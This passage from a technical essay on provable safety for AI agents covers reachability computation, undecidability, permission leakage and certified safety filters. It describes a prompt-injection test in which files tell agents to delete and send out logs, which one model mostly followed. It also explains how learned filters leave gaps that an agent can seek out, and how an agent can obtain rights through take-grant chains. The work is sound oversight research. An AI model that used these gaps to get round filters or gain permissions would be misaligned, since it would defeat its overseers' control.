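Delay makes the first premise harder to meet because the state then has to include recent history, as Kiss, Molnar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Control Barrier Functionals*. In the bank account example, a balance of 3 units normally gives a window of one step. If a payment of 2 units is already on its way and a freeze will not stop it, the window is zero, but an overseer who looks only at the balance would think it is still one step.

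The fourth premise requires a maximum latency, so an average or a median is not enough. A guardrail with a median latency of 4.7 seconds takes longer than that half the time. Engineers can enforce a maximum by making the agent wait for a verdict or by stopping it automatically when none arrives, provided waiting and stopping are safe.

Every premise has to hold, so small doubts add up. An analyst who is 95% sure of each of the six premises can be only 70% sure that all six hold, if no two are ever wrong at once.

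An argument of this kind could form part of a safety case, the structured, evidence-based argument about risk that regulators expect in industries such as nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes full safety cases as a future goal. It argues that they probably cannot yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A reachability argument avoids part of this difficulty because it does not rely on predicting the agent's choices, but a more capable agent may still find an action that the analyst left out.

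## The cost and limits of computing reachable sets

The cart is described by two numbers and the small bank account has only twelve states, so both can be solved exactly. An AI agent's environment may have thousands of parts that change independently. For systems that large, even a conservative approximation of the reachable set or kernel can be too hard to compute.

### The curse of dimensionality

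Hamilton-Jacobi solvers usually store the value function, V, on a grid. With 100 grid points per dimension, the grid for the cart holds 10,000 values, one for each combination of distance and speed. Each additional state variable multiplies that number by 100. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

| Variables in the state | Values to store | Memory at 8 bytes per value |
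|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kilobytes |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 8 megabytes |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 800 megabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 800 million terabytes |

Faster hardware raises the limit only a little. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver that runs on a single workstation graphics card. It solves a three-dimensional chase between two aircraft in 9 milliseconds, so a robot could recompute the reachable tube while it moves. Engineers used to do such calculations in advance, typically over minutes to hours.

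Computing the reachable set for a four-dimensional chase takes 16 milliseconds on a grid with 31 points per dimension and 220 milliseconds on one with 51. The finer grid has about seven times as many points but takes more than 13 times as long, partly because it also needs shorter time steps. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of points, a grid with 51 points per dimension would take about ten minutes in six dimensions, 17 days in eight and more than a century in ten. The graphics card would run out of memory at six dimensions. Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods for problems with more than four dimensions.

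An ordinary grid solution, like the one for air traffic, is not a guaranteed over-approximation, because V can change between grid points. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) gives an algorithm for systems that move in discrete steps. It computes lower and upper bounds on V for every grid cell, allowing for the error inside the cell. The lower bound gives a set that is guaranteed to contain every unsafe state, and smaller cells make this set tighter. Each added dimension still multiplies the number of cells, so the method does not reduce the computation needed.

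### Splitting a system into parts

Suppose an agent controls two carts, each with its own motor, brake and wall, and the system fails if either cart hits its wall. The joint state has four variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable has 100 million points. But neither cart affects the other, so an analyst can compute their value functions, V₁ and V₂, separately on grids of 10,000 points each. The joint value is exactly the smaller of the two.

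*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) splits a ten-variable model of a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, into two four-variable parts for horizontal motion and a two-variable part for height. With 50 points per variable, the full grid would have almost 10¹⁷ points, and the calculation would take about three million years at the paper's estimate of a millisecond per point. The three parts together took two to three hours on a 2015 laptop. The split relies on the drone hovering nearly level, where the parts do not affect one another.

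Splitting can mark an unsafe state as safe when the parts share a control. Suppose the two carts share one brake, which can act on only one of them at a time. Both are moving at 10 m/s and are 30 metres from their walls. Each could stop within 25 metres if it had the brake to itself, so V₁ and V₂ are both 5, and the combined value marks the state as safe. But the brake can at most cancel the combined push of the two motors, so the carts' speeds always add up to at least 20 m/s. They have 60 metres left in total, so one of them hits its wall within three seconds.

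He, Mariappan and colleagues study this problem in *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, presented in December 2025. A "leaking corner" is a state where the combined value differs from the true one. In safety problems like the one with the shared brake, each part of the calculation is done as if it had full use of the control. The combined value is then too high, so the computed unsafe set is too small and is no longer an over-approximation.

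Their method looks for states where V₁ and V₂ are close together, since both parts need the control most urgently there, and recomputes V around those states on the full grid. They tested it on a six-variable drone model that had no opponent, using 21 grid points per dimension. After a single step of 0.02 seconds, the split calculation had wrong values at 3.9 million of 86 million points. The correction fixed all of them but took about 50 seconds, and a calculation covering 0.1 seconds of flight took more than four minutes.

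Bansal and colleagues describe approximate splits that err on the side of safety. The analysis of each part treats some outside variables as a disturbance that can take its worst value at any moment. This can be very cautious. For example, if the analysis of each cart assumed that the other always had the brake, it would count every moving cart as doomed.

Software can be hard to split for a similar reason. A mailbox and a bank account are connected if the agent can reset the bank password by email, even though they look like separate systems.

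### Starting from an earlier answer

Conditions often change after an analyst has computed V. The wind may pick up, or an administrator may give an agent a new permission. A solver normally starts again from the margin function, but it can instead start from the V computed for the old conditions, which is called a warm start.

In the quadcopter example, recomputing one four-dimensional part for new wind data took 5,752 seconds from scratch and 659 seconds with a warm start. Herbert and colleagues reduced this to 42 seconds by also running the calculation on a coarse grid first. Once the calculation converges, the result is either exact or conservative. In 2026, *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* used warm starts to repair an approximate value function locally while a system is running.

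Warm-starting reduces the number of rounds but not the size of the grid, so it does not make larger systems feasible. The old safe set may also be wrong while the new one is being computed, which took 207 seconds on average for the ten-variable drone in simulated flights. An administrator who gives an agent a new permission should therefore finish the calculation before the permission takes effect.

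### Propagating shapes instead of points

A forward reachable set does not need a value at every grid point. Set propagation describes the whole set as a geometric shape and moves the shape forward step by step. One common choice is the zonotope, which consists of a centre c and a list of vectors called generators:

Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ : every α is between −1 and 1 }

A box in 100 dimensions has about 10³⁰ corners, but as a zonotope it needs only a centre and 100 generators, or 10,100 numbers.

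The cart shows how the method works. Suppose the motor's push, u, is constant during each second. Then one second changes the distance and speed as follows:

new distance = distance − speed − u/2, and new speed = speed + u

Since u lies between 0 and 2, it can be written as 1 + α. For a cart that starts at rest 100 metres from the wall, the reachable states are

after one second: (99.5, 1) + α₁(−0.5, 1)

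after two seconds: (98, 2) + α₁(−1.5, 1) + α₂(−0.5, 1)

The shortest distance after two seconds is 98 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 96 metres, which the cart reaches at full acceleration. After ten seconds, the centre is at 50 metres and the ten generators can together subtract another 50, so the cart can just reach the wall.

Each step adds a generator for the agent's latest choice, so the list becomes unwieldy over a long run. Software can merge generators into fewer, larger ones, which makes the set bigger but keeps it an over-approximation. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) avoids the growth with support functions, which give only the furthest extent of the set in a chosen direction. If F depends on distance alone, that one number per step is enough. *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and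 High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) keeps the matrix that describes the dynamics at full size but represents the sets in small blocks.

These methods work best for affine systems, in which each rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables and inputs plus a constant. The largest reported case comes from "Numerical verification of affine systems with up to a billion dimensions" (2019), cited in *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024). Reaching that size required starting states that varied in only a few dimensions, a safety check that involved only a few combinations of variables, and a system in which most variables affected few others.

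Software rarely behaves like an affine system, because it contains many conditions such as "if the password is correct, open the account". A hybrid zonotope can describe such branches by adding binary variables. According to *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023), a hybrid zonotope with n binary variables is a union of 2ⁿ simpler sets. Thirty conditions can therefore produce more than a billion sets, even though the description stays short.

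Zonotopes are also less suited to computing kernels, because pruning repeatedly intersects sets and the intersection of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope. *Lagrangian Approximations for Stochastic Reachability of a Target Tube* (2018) rejects zonotopes for one of its sets because they would make that set too large and void the guarantee. An overseer's kernel has the same problem because it has to err towards being too small.

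Neural networks are another obstacle. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that set-based checks work only for controllers with hundreds of neurons, because the computed sets become too loose for larger ones. For a motion planner with millions of neurons, it instead verifies a small controller that follows the planner's proposals. A worst-case analysis of an AI agent avoids this problem because it allows for every action the language model could take instead of analyzing the model itself.

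### Learned value functions

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V from a state and a time. Training picks random states and times, measures how far the estimate is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality there, and adjusts the network to shrink this error, called the residual. Memory use depends on the network's size instead of the number of grid points.

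Neural networks can handle far larger systems than grids. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. Their network learns V in stages, working backwards from the final time. At each state, the method tries every control at its highest and lowest setting and keeps the better one, so it does not need the gradient of V. They also trained a safety filter for a small racing car whose sensor input has more than 16,000 dimensions, and the filter avoided collisions on a physical car. Their training puts extra weight on states that the network wrongly classifies as safe, but this does not prove that no such states remain.

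DeepReach penalises overestimates and underestimates of V equally, so it can easily mark unsafe states as safe. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the network towards a function slightly below the true V. If training succeeded perfectly, the computed unsafe set would contain the true one, and the estimate would be too low by at most ε times the time remaining, where ε is a chosen margin.

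The tests of ConDR covered systems with up to 13 variables, including a six-variable version of the aircraft chase. That version only restates the three-variable game in different coordinates, so the network could be checked against a grid solution. ConDR wrongly marked 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.2% for DeepReach.

Proving that a trained network never errs in the dangerous direction is much harder. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to search for any state and time at which the residual exceeds a limit. If the solver finds one, the method retrains the network near that point. If it proves there are none, the limit bounds the error in V everywhere, and slightly enlarging the computed set gives a true over-approximation.

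The case study had two state variables and a network with 16 neurons. The longest check took 5,537 seconds and certified an error of at most 0.243. An attempt to reduce this limit by another 10% failed because the solver found a counterexample that further training could not fix. The solver needs more computation as the network grows, so such proofs are still far from handling the 80-dimensional systems.

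*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) also combines a search for counterexamples with periodic attempts at a formal proof. It argues that searching the state space more systematically yields more useful counterexamples and may make the final proof easier. It builds on a pipeline that first learns the system's dynamics from data, so a successful proof covers the learned model, which may differ from the real system.

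### Why a low error rate is not enough

When a proof would take too much computation, researchers often test a learned value function on random samples. Givens and colleagues drew 200,000 states and times for each system. From these they computed a limit and found, with 99.9% confidence, that the residual stays within it on at least 99% of the space they sampled from. But they acknowledge that the theorem guaranteeing that the computed set is an over-approximation requires the limit to hold everywhere.

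The remaining 1% can be large. In two dimensions, a square with 1% of the area is a tenth as wide as the whole space. In 13 dimensions, a box with 1% of the volume is 70% as wide as the whole space in every direction.

A learned tube's error rate can also be small and still matter. Suppose the tube wrongly marks one state in a million as safe, and a company's ordinary work visits a thousand states a day at random. The company would reach a wrongly marked state about once in three years. An agent that looks for such a state could enter it on the first day, because the error bound applies to states drawn from the analyst's distribution, not to states the agent chooses. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* similarly notes that conformal prediction, a popular statistical method, assumes that test cases resemble the earlier data, and that a controller that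 reacts to its surroundings often breaks this assumption.

In the aircraft chase, Givens and colleagues started simulations from states that the grid solution had shown to be safe, so a correct filter could have prevented every collision. In the six-variable version, ConDR's network misjudged fewer than one unsafe state in a thousand, but 2.1% of runs with its filter still ended in a collision when the pursuer simply turned towards its target. Against a pursuer that had learned a worst-case strategy, 7.8% of runs ended in a collision, about half the rate with no filter. That pursuer's strategy came from a separate DeepReach model, so it had not trained against ConDR.

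If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks quickly, it also rewards any route on which the filter fails to interrupt the agent, so an agent can find these gaps without being malicious.

More samples are not a practical remedy in high dimensions. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study how many random runs it takes to recover a forward reachable set with no point misplaced by more than a distance r. They point out that an estimate can miss very little probability and still leave out a thin region far from everything it found. They prove that any method based on independent random samples needs, in the worst case, at least about

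N = ( e^(nLT) · Rⁿ / (2ⁿ⁺¹ · rⁿ) ) · ln( 1/(2δ) )

samples. Here n is the number of dimensions, R measures the size of the starting set, T is the length of time, L is the Lipschitz constant and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With R ten times r, LT equal to 1 and δ at 5%, this comes to about 210 samples in two dimensions, 7 million in six and 600 trillion in thirteen. Choosing each new sample in the light of earlier ones reduced the number in their experiments, but the number still rose steeply with dimension.

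Learned value functions are still useful as early warnings, or as candidates that a proof could later verify. The same caution applies to value functions that researchers now train on language models' internal representations.

### State explosion

Programs have separate states instead of a continuous range, so a checker can in principle examine each one without any grid error. But there can be too many combinations to check, a problem computer scientists call state explosion. A network of 30 servers, each either compromised or not, has about a billion states. If the agent can have any of four levels of access to each server, the network has about 10¹⁸.

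Researchers who analyse security protocols, the rules for exchanging messages securely, have faced this problem for decades. Like the analysis of an AI agent, theirs considers the worst case. They usually assume an attacker who can intercept, replay or alter any message on the network but cannot break the encryption. The state includes how far each conversation has got and what the attacker has learned. Ten conversations with five stages each have about 10 million combinations of stages. If the attacker may also have seen any subset of 40 messages, the number of states can reach 10¹⁹.

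A small model can still reveal real flaws. In the mid-1990s Gavin Lowe used an automatic checker on a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder had published in 1978. The model had only one honest party on each side and one attacker, but the checker found a way for the attacker to impersonate one party to the other. Lowe repaired the protocol and proved by hand that if the repaired version was safe in the small model, it was safe with any number of participants. Without such a proof, finding no flaws in a small model does not show that a larger one is safe.

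Compact descriptions can sometimes avoid listing states individually. By 1990, researchers had used binary decision diagrams, which store a large set of yes-or-no combinations as a small graph, to check some circuits with more than 10²⁰ states. For other systems, the graph becomes enormous. In one example in *Reachability Analysis Using Constrained Polynomial Logical Zonotopes* (2024), a calculation with decision diagrams did not finish in a reasonable time after the first two steps. A version of zonotopes for yes-or-no variables gave the exact answer quickly, while a simpler version gave a set far larger than the true one. The time and memory needed therefore depend on the system's structure as well as the number of states, and it is hard to know in advance which description will work.

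### Questions no algorithm can settle

No amount of computing power is enough to compute reachable sets for programs in general. Suppose a checker could always tell whether an agent will ever delete a certain key. Someone could then give it an agent that runs an arbitrary program and deletes the key if and only if that program finishes. The checker's answer would also show whether the program ever finishes. Deciding this is the halting problem, which Alan Turing's work of 1936 shows is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every program.

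Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies this argument to AI agents. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi considers an agent that an attacker has modified arbitrarily, and proves that no algorithm can always decide whether such an agent will ever violate corrigibility.

For a fixed, finite horizon, however, Nayebi shows that an auditor can certify safety in randomised polynomial time, meaning that the algorithm uses random choices and its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The auditor can also prove the result to others without revealing private details of the agent. But this case concerns one given agent, and a bound that holds for every agent has to cover every sequence of actions that any of them could choose.

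A worst-case analysis doesn't depend on the agent's program, so reachability is decidable if the environment has finitely many states. It becomes undecidable again if the agent can run its own programs through a shell, because those programs become part of the environment.

A real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking its behaviour is decidable. But one gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, so this makes no practical difference.

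Systems that mix software with physical processes raise the same difficulty. A hybrid automaton models such a system as a finite number of modes, each with its own differential equation, like a heating system that is either on or off. If the only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same speed, and the automaton can only reset them or compare them with fixed numbers, an algorithm can always decide which states are reachable. If the automaton can also pause clocks, as it would need to for a deadline that counts only office hours, the question is undecidable in general. In 1995, Thomas Henzinger and colleagues worked out much of the division between decidable and undecidable cases, and found that quite small extensions of the decidable cases make the question undecidable.

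Undecidability rules out an algorithm that always gives the right yes-or-no answer, but not one that sometimes raises a false alarm. Solanki and colleagues use a solver of the second kind. It checks formulas from a class that is undecidable in general, so it allows a small numerical tolerance. As a result, its counterexamples may be false, but when it reports that there are none, the proof is valid.

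### Can an access right leak?

The question most relevant to an AI agent may be whether it can obtain a permission it does not have. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied this question in 1976. They described a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table if certain rights are already present. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. Commands can also create and delete rows and columns.

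A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell of the access table that did not contain it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a given right can leak. They showed that the table can simulate a general-purpose computer. Each new row adds memory, and the right leaks only if the simulated computation finishes. The proof depends on the ability to keep creating rows, and an agent that can create accounts, access tokens or further agents has this kind of ability.

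Without commands that create anything, the problem becomes decidable but can still be very hard. A table with 20 users, 50 objects and five possible rights has 5,000 possible entries, each present or absent, so there are 2^5,000 possible tables. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that this restricted problem is complete for polynomial space, and all known general algorithms for such complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

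An analyst can avoid most of the computation by ignoring every command that takes rights away, provided the remaining commands require only that certain rights be present. Gaining a right then never blocks a later step, so the computer can keep adding every right that some command permits until nothing changes. This takes at most 5,000 additions. Ignoring the removals can only enlarge the set of obtainable rights, so the result is an over-approximation.

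The take-grant model makes the problem easy by fixing the commands in advance. It represents users and objects as points in a graph, and rights as arrows between them. A user with a "take" right over another point can copy that point's rights, and a user with a "grant" right over it can give it their own. Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed in 1977 that an algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether a right can leak, even though the model allows users to create new points.

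An AI agent can sometimes obtain rights from a program even if it is only allowed to grant rights to that program. Suppose the agent may grant rights to a payroll program that can read the salary file, but may not take rights from it. The agent can create a shared folder, keep the right to take from it, and give the program the right to grant to it. If the program then grants the folder its right to read the salary file, the agent can take that right from the folder. When every point in the graph is an active user or program, and any of them may cooperate, the agent can obtain a right if a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing in any direction, connects it to a user or program that already has the right.

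A company gets this fast answer only if its permission system follows the fixed rules. A single custom command outside those rules can invalidate the answer.

### Decidable but still too large

To check whether an intervention will arrive in time, an overseer only has to calculate forward over the latency, τ, rather than over unlimited time. If the agent can make only a limited number of calls in that time and each call has a limited effect, the question is decidable, but there can still be far too many possibilities to check one by one.

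If an agent can choose from 50 possible calls at each step, there are about 10³⁴ sequences of 20 calls. At a billion sequences a second, checking them all would take about 300 million billion years. Dynamic programming avoids most of this work when many sequences lead to the same state, but not when nearly every sequence leads to a different one.

When an agent acts by writing free text, even a single step allows too many actions to check one by one. A command of 100 characters, drawn from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, has about 10¹⁹⁸ possible forms. Most of them do nothing, but the checker can't skip any without first determining what they do.

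Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every security protocol whether an attacker can learn a secret. Michaël Rusinowitch and Mathieu Turuani showed in 2001 that limiting the number of times the protocol runs makes the problem decidable, under the usual assumptions about encryption. The limited problem is NP-complete, so all known general algorithms for it can take exponential time.

A time limit therefore removes the logical obstacle for an overseer, but computing an answer before the agent acts is still difficult in practice. To finish in time, an analyst usually has to group many real states into one and accept the resulting false alarms.

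## Certificates for agents that act through software tools

An engineer can make an agent's environment small enough to analyse by describing it with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, which Baheri and Wei call predicates. For an agent that pays invoices, the engineer might ask whether a member of staff has approved the current invoice, whether the payee is new, and whether money has gone to the wrong supplier. These three predicates give at most eight states, however long the transcript grows.

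### From transcripts to a finite model

The actions in such a model are types of tool call. "Pay a known supplier" and "pay a new account" could be two types, each covering millions of possible requests. Any detail of a request that matters for safety has to appear in either the type or the state. If the only type were "pay", the model would treat a payment to a regular supplier and a payment to a thief as the same action. The type HALT, which ends the task and hands control to a person, is always available.

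A safety filter for such a model lists the call types permitted in each state, always including HALT. If the agent proposes a forbidden call, the filter can end the task, or reject the call and prompt the agent again. Baheri and Wei used the second option in their tests with language models, but ended the task at the fourth rejection in a row.

Software can check some predicates more reliably than others. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) gives the example of an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. Software can check a daily payment limit by addition, but it needs a classifier to judge whether an email contains personal data, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong. When the classifier is wrong, the filter looks up the wrong state and may permit a call that it should block.

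*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) avoids some of this guesswork by reading facts directly from the tools' records, but it assumes that no other process changes those records. That assumption would often be false in an office, where a manager could withdraw approval for an invoice just after the filter had checked it.

### What the model assumes

Baheri and Wei make four assumptions. The first, the Markov assumption, is that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the state and the next call, not on the rest of the transcript. These probabilities also have to stay the same throughout the task.

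The second is that harm is permanent, so a system that enters the failure set, F, never leaves it. This suits irreversible acts such as deleting a database, and it means an agent cannot hide a failure by undoing the damage afterwards.

The third is that HALT always works and is always safe. This would be false for the agent that runs a water tank's pumps, because the tank can overflow after the agent stops.

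The fourth assumption is that the environment responds to a call in the same way whichever agent makes it. This would be false if, for example, a colleague approved requests from a familiar assistant more readily than those from a new one.

### The most dangerous permitted agent

Suppose for now that the analyst knows the probability of every outcome of every call. The highest risk that any permitted agent can pose with k calls left is

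riskₖ(s) = max over permitted calls a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × riskₖ₋₁(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that call a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum covers every possible s′. The risk is 1 in F, 0 after HALT, and 0 outside F when no calls are left. This is the same backward calculation as for the value function V, except that it produces a probability instead of a margin.

Suppose the bank's fraud check misses one bad transfer in a hundred and a rejected transfer changes nothing. With one call left, the worst agent has a 1% chance of causing harm. With two calls left, the chance is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.99%, and with six it is 5.9%.

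The calculation uses only the present state, but it covers agents that remember everything, act at random or change strategy partway through. Baheri and Wei prove that none of these agents can do more harm than one that always picks the most dangerous permitted call. Under the Markov assumption, memory gives an agent no extra information about what a call will do.

### Learning the probabilities from logs

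In practice, the analyst has to estimate the probabilities from logs of earlier tasks. The agent that produced the logs chose its calls based on what had already happened, which can bias the estimates. Suppose a call fails half the time, and an agent repeats it until it succeeds. An analyst who estimates the failure rate from one such run will get 31% on average, because the run always ends with a success.

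Baheri and Wei avoid this bias by fixing the sample size before anyone looks at the logs. For each combination of state and call, they choose a number n, use exactly the first n recorded outcomes and discard the rest, so whether an outcome counts is decided before it happens. If the logs contain fewer than n outcomes, they ignore those outcomes and assume that the worst possible outcome could be certain, so missing data can loosen the certificate but not invalidate it.

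Even an unbiased estimate can be off by chance, so the method allows for every set of probabilities close to the observed frequencies. The differences between the true and observed probabilities, added up over all outcomes, may be as large as

β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2ᵐ − 2) × R / δ ) )

Here, m is the number of possible outcomes of the call, R is the number of state and call combinations with uncertain outcomes, and δ is the accepted chance that the logs are misleading. The calculation then shifts at most β/2 of the probability from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous ones.

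The table applies this to the bank's fraud check, with two possible outcomes, one uncertain combination and δ = 5%. The check missed 1% of the transfers in the logs.

| Bad transfers in the logs | Highest miss rate allowed for | Certified risk over six calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.3% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 13% |
| 100,000 | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| True values | 1% | 5.9% |

The analyst must also list every possible outcome of each call in advance, but does not need to specify how likely each one is. The certificate is invalid if the list omits an outcome that can happen, while including outcomes that never happen only makes the bound looser.

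### What "every admissible controller" means

The main theorem states that, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, every admissible controller has a chance of entering F within T calls that is no higher than the computed risk. A controller is admissible if the filter permits every call it executes. It can be a language model, a script or an attacker who has taken over the agent. An agent that bypasses the filter is not admissible, so the certificate does not cover it.

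The same confidence applies to all admissible controllers at once. The bound holds for every one of them if the logs are representative, but may fail for some otherwise. An attacker therefore gains nothing by searching many strategies for one for which the logs happened to give a wrong bound. Learned value functions lack this protection, because an agent can look for the states where they are wrong.

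The guarantee also lets the engineer use the same logs to design and certify the filter. Normally, data used to choose a design is a poor test of that design. But here the confidence sets describe only how the environment responds to calls, and their accuracy does not depend on which calls the filter later forbids.

The predicates will rarely satisfy the Markov assumption exactly. Let η be the largest difference between the outcome probabilities for the same state and call under two different histories, again summed over all outcomes. Baheri and Wei prove that allowing for this difference adds at most Tη/2 to the certified risk. With η = 0.01 and 20 calls, the addition is at most 10 percentage points. Keeping it to one point requires η to be at most 0.001, so for long tasks the predicates must leave out very little of the history that affects outcomes.

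### Choosing what to forbid

A filter that permits only HALT has no risk but is useless. Baheri and Wei's algorithm looks for a better one by permitting every call at first, then forbidding one call in one state at a time until the certified risk is within the budget, ε. At each step, it favors the call whose removal reduces risk the most for the least loss of usefulness, measured by how often a competent agent makes that call in that state. It also avoids cutting off the route to the goal if it can. The algorithm runs in a few seconds but may not find the least restrictive filter.

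If the company accepts some risk, an ideal filter may not exist. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) study filters, also called shields, for Markov decision processes, which are models where an agent chooses actions with random outcomes. They prove that no filter can both always keep the risk within a limit and avoid changing the actions of every agent that already respects the limit.

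For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent receives invoice A or invoice B. The agent has one chance to misuse the invoice it receives, which would be certain to cause harm, and the company accepts up to a 50% risk of harm. An agent that would misuse only one of the invoices is within the limit, but one that would misuse both always causes harm. When an agent tries to misuse A, the filter has no information about what the agent would have done with B. To guarantee the limit, the filter has to block misuse of at least one invoice, so it sometimes stops an agent that was within the limit.

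Heck and colleagues also show that a common type of filter, which blocks any action that raises the risk too much in a single step, does not limit the total risk, because several acceptable increases can add up to an unacceptable one. Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by calculating the risk of the whole task.

### Tests with known answers

Baheri and Wei first tested the certificate on a seven-by-seven grid, where they knew the true probabilities and could check it exactly. The agent had 16 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one, 16% of moves slipped, and the nine cells in the middle were unsafe. Without a filter, the worst agent was almost certain to enter the unsafe cells. With a filter built from 12,000 logged runs and a budget of 10%, the certified risk was 7.2% and the exact worst-case risk was 0.9%.

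The certificate was correct, but it was about eight times the true risk. For the same filter, the certificate fell from 0.189 with 3,000 runs to 0.023 with 120,000. Discarding surplus data also made the filter stricter, so that it forbade 50.5% of the available moves, compared with 25.5% if the method could have used every sample. In another test, with 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certificate.

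The second test used a simulated file system. The agent had to change a file in a protected directory after obtaining confirmation. It could cause harm by giving itself write permission too early and then changing or deleting files there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs covered 4,000 runs by a competent agent that did neither. Baheri and Wei built five filters from the same logs and tested each against an adversary.

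| Basis of the filter | Certified risk | Adversary's success rate | Share of calls forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies, treated as exact | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Behaviour of the agent in the logs | 0, for that agent only | 100% | 0% |
| Ban on calls seen fewer than ten times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian 95% intervals | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Confidence sets with a fixed sample size | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

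The dangerous calls never appeared in the logs, so the first filter gave them a probability of zero and failed. The last filter used worst-case assumptions for those calls and blocked the ones that could lead to harm. A company using this method therefore needs logs of normal work but does not have to wait for accidents.

### Tests with language models

Baheri and Wei then put seven controllers behind a filter built only from the scripted agent's logs. One was the scripted agent. The other six were three small Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba published in 2024, each run with and without randomness in its answers. In 39 of each controller's 150 runs, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out.

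None of the 1,050 runs with the filter ended in harm, whereas without it the share ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the controller. Without the filter, the largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacks. The filter blocked the deletion each time, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. The filter raised a medium-sized model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because a refusal prompted it to go back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model always began with a forbidden call when its answers had no randomness, and it never completed the task.

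Zero failures in 150 runs is consistent with a failure rate of up to 2% for each controller, at 95% confidence. The models were also weak by the standards of late 2026, although the theorem does not depend on the model's ability. A stronger model would mainly test whether the list of calls and outcomes was complete. The list was complete in this sandbox because Baheri and Wei had written the environment.

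### Testing the Markov assumption

The certificate fails if the predicates leave out something important, so Baheri and Wei looked for signs of this in the logs. For each combination of state and call, they tested whether the outcome also depended on the previous state. They found no such dependence in the 160 combinations tested on the grid or the 15 in the sandbox. When they deleted the predicate that records confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven combinations it could check.

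Passing the test does not prove the assumption, because the test covers only situations in the logs and only the form of memory it looks for. The data quickly become too sparse as the test looks further back. When the test on the grid also accounted for the previous action, no combination had enough data to check.

The test cannot provide a reliable value for η either. The largest difference it measured on the grid was 0.14, which is no more than chance would produce. But if an analyst used 0.14 as η for a task of 16 calls, Tη/2 would be 1.12, and a risk bound above 1 excludes no level of risk. Finding a useful η requires knowledge of the software as well as logs.

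*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) builds similar checks into a method for modelling how reliably agents complete tasks. The fitted models passed these checks on all seven controlled data sets, but the paper leaves applying the method to raw records from standard agent benchmarks to future work.

### Predicting what an agent usually does

Many monitoring systems instead predict what a particular agent is likely to do. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) also uses predicates to define the states, but its model contains no choice of action. It records runs of one agent and counts how often each state follows another. These counts produce a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for the next state given the current one. In one household example, the agent went from a state with the stove off to one with it on in 31 of 184 cases, so the chain gives that step a probability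 of 17%.

While the agent works, the monitor uses the chain to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe. If the estimate falls below a threshold θ, the monitor can halt the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

Wang and colleagues measured warning times in seven scenarios in Apollo, a driving system whose controller is not a language model. The monitor raised an alarm before every collision or traffic violation, but the warning times varied widely.

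| Threshold θ | Average warning in each scenario (s) | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 | 100% |

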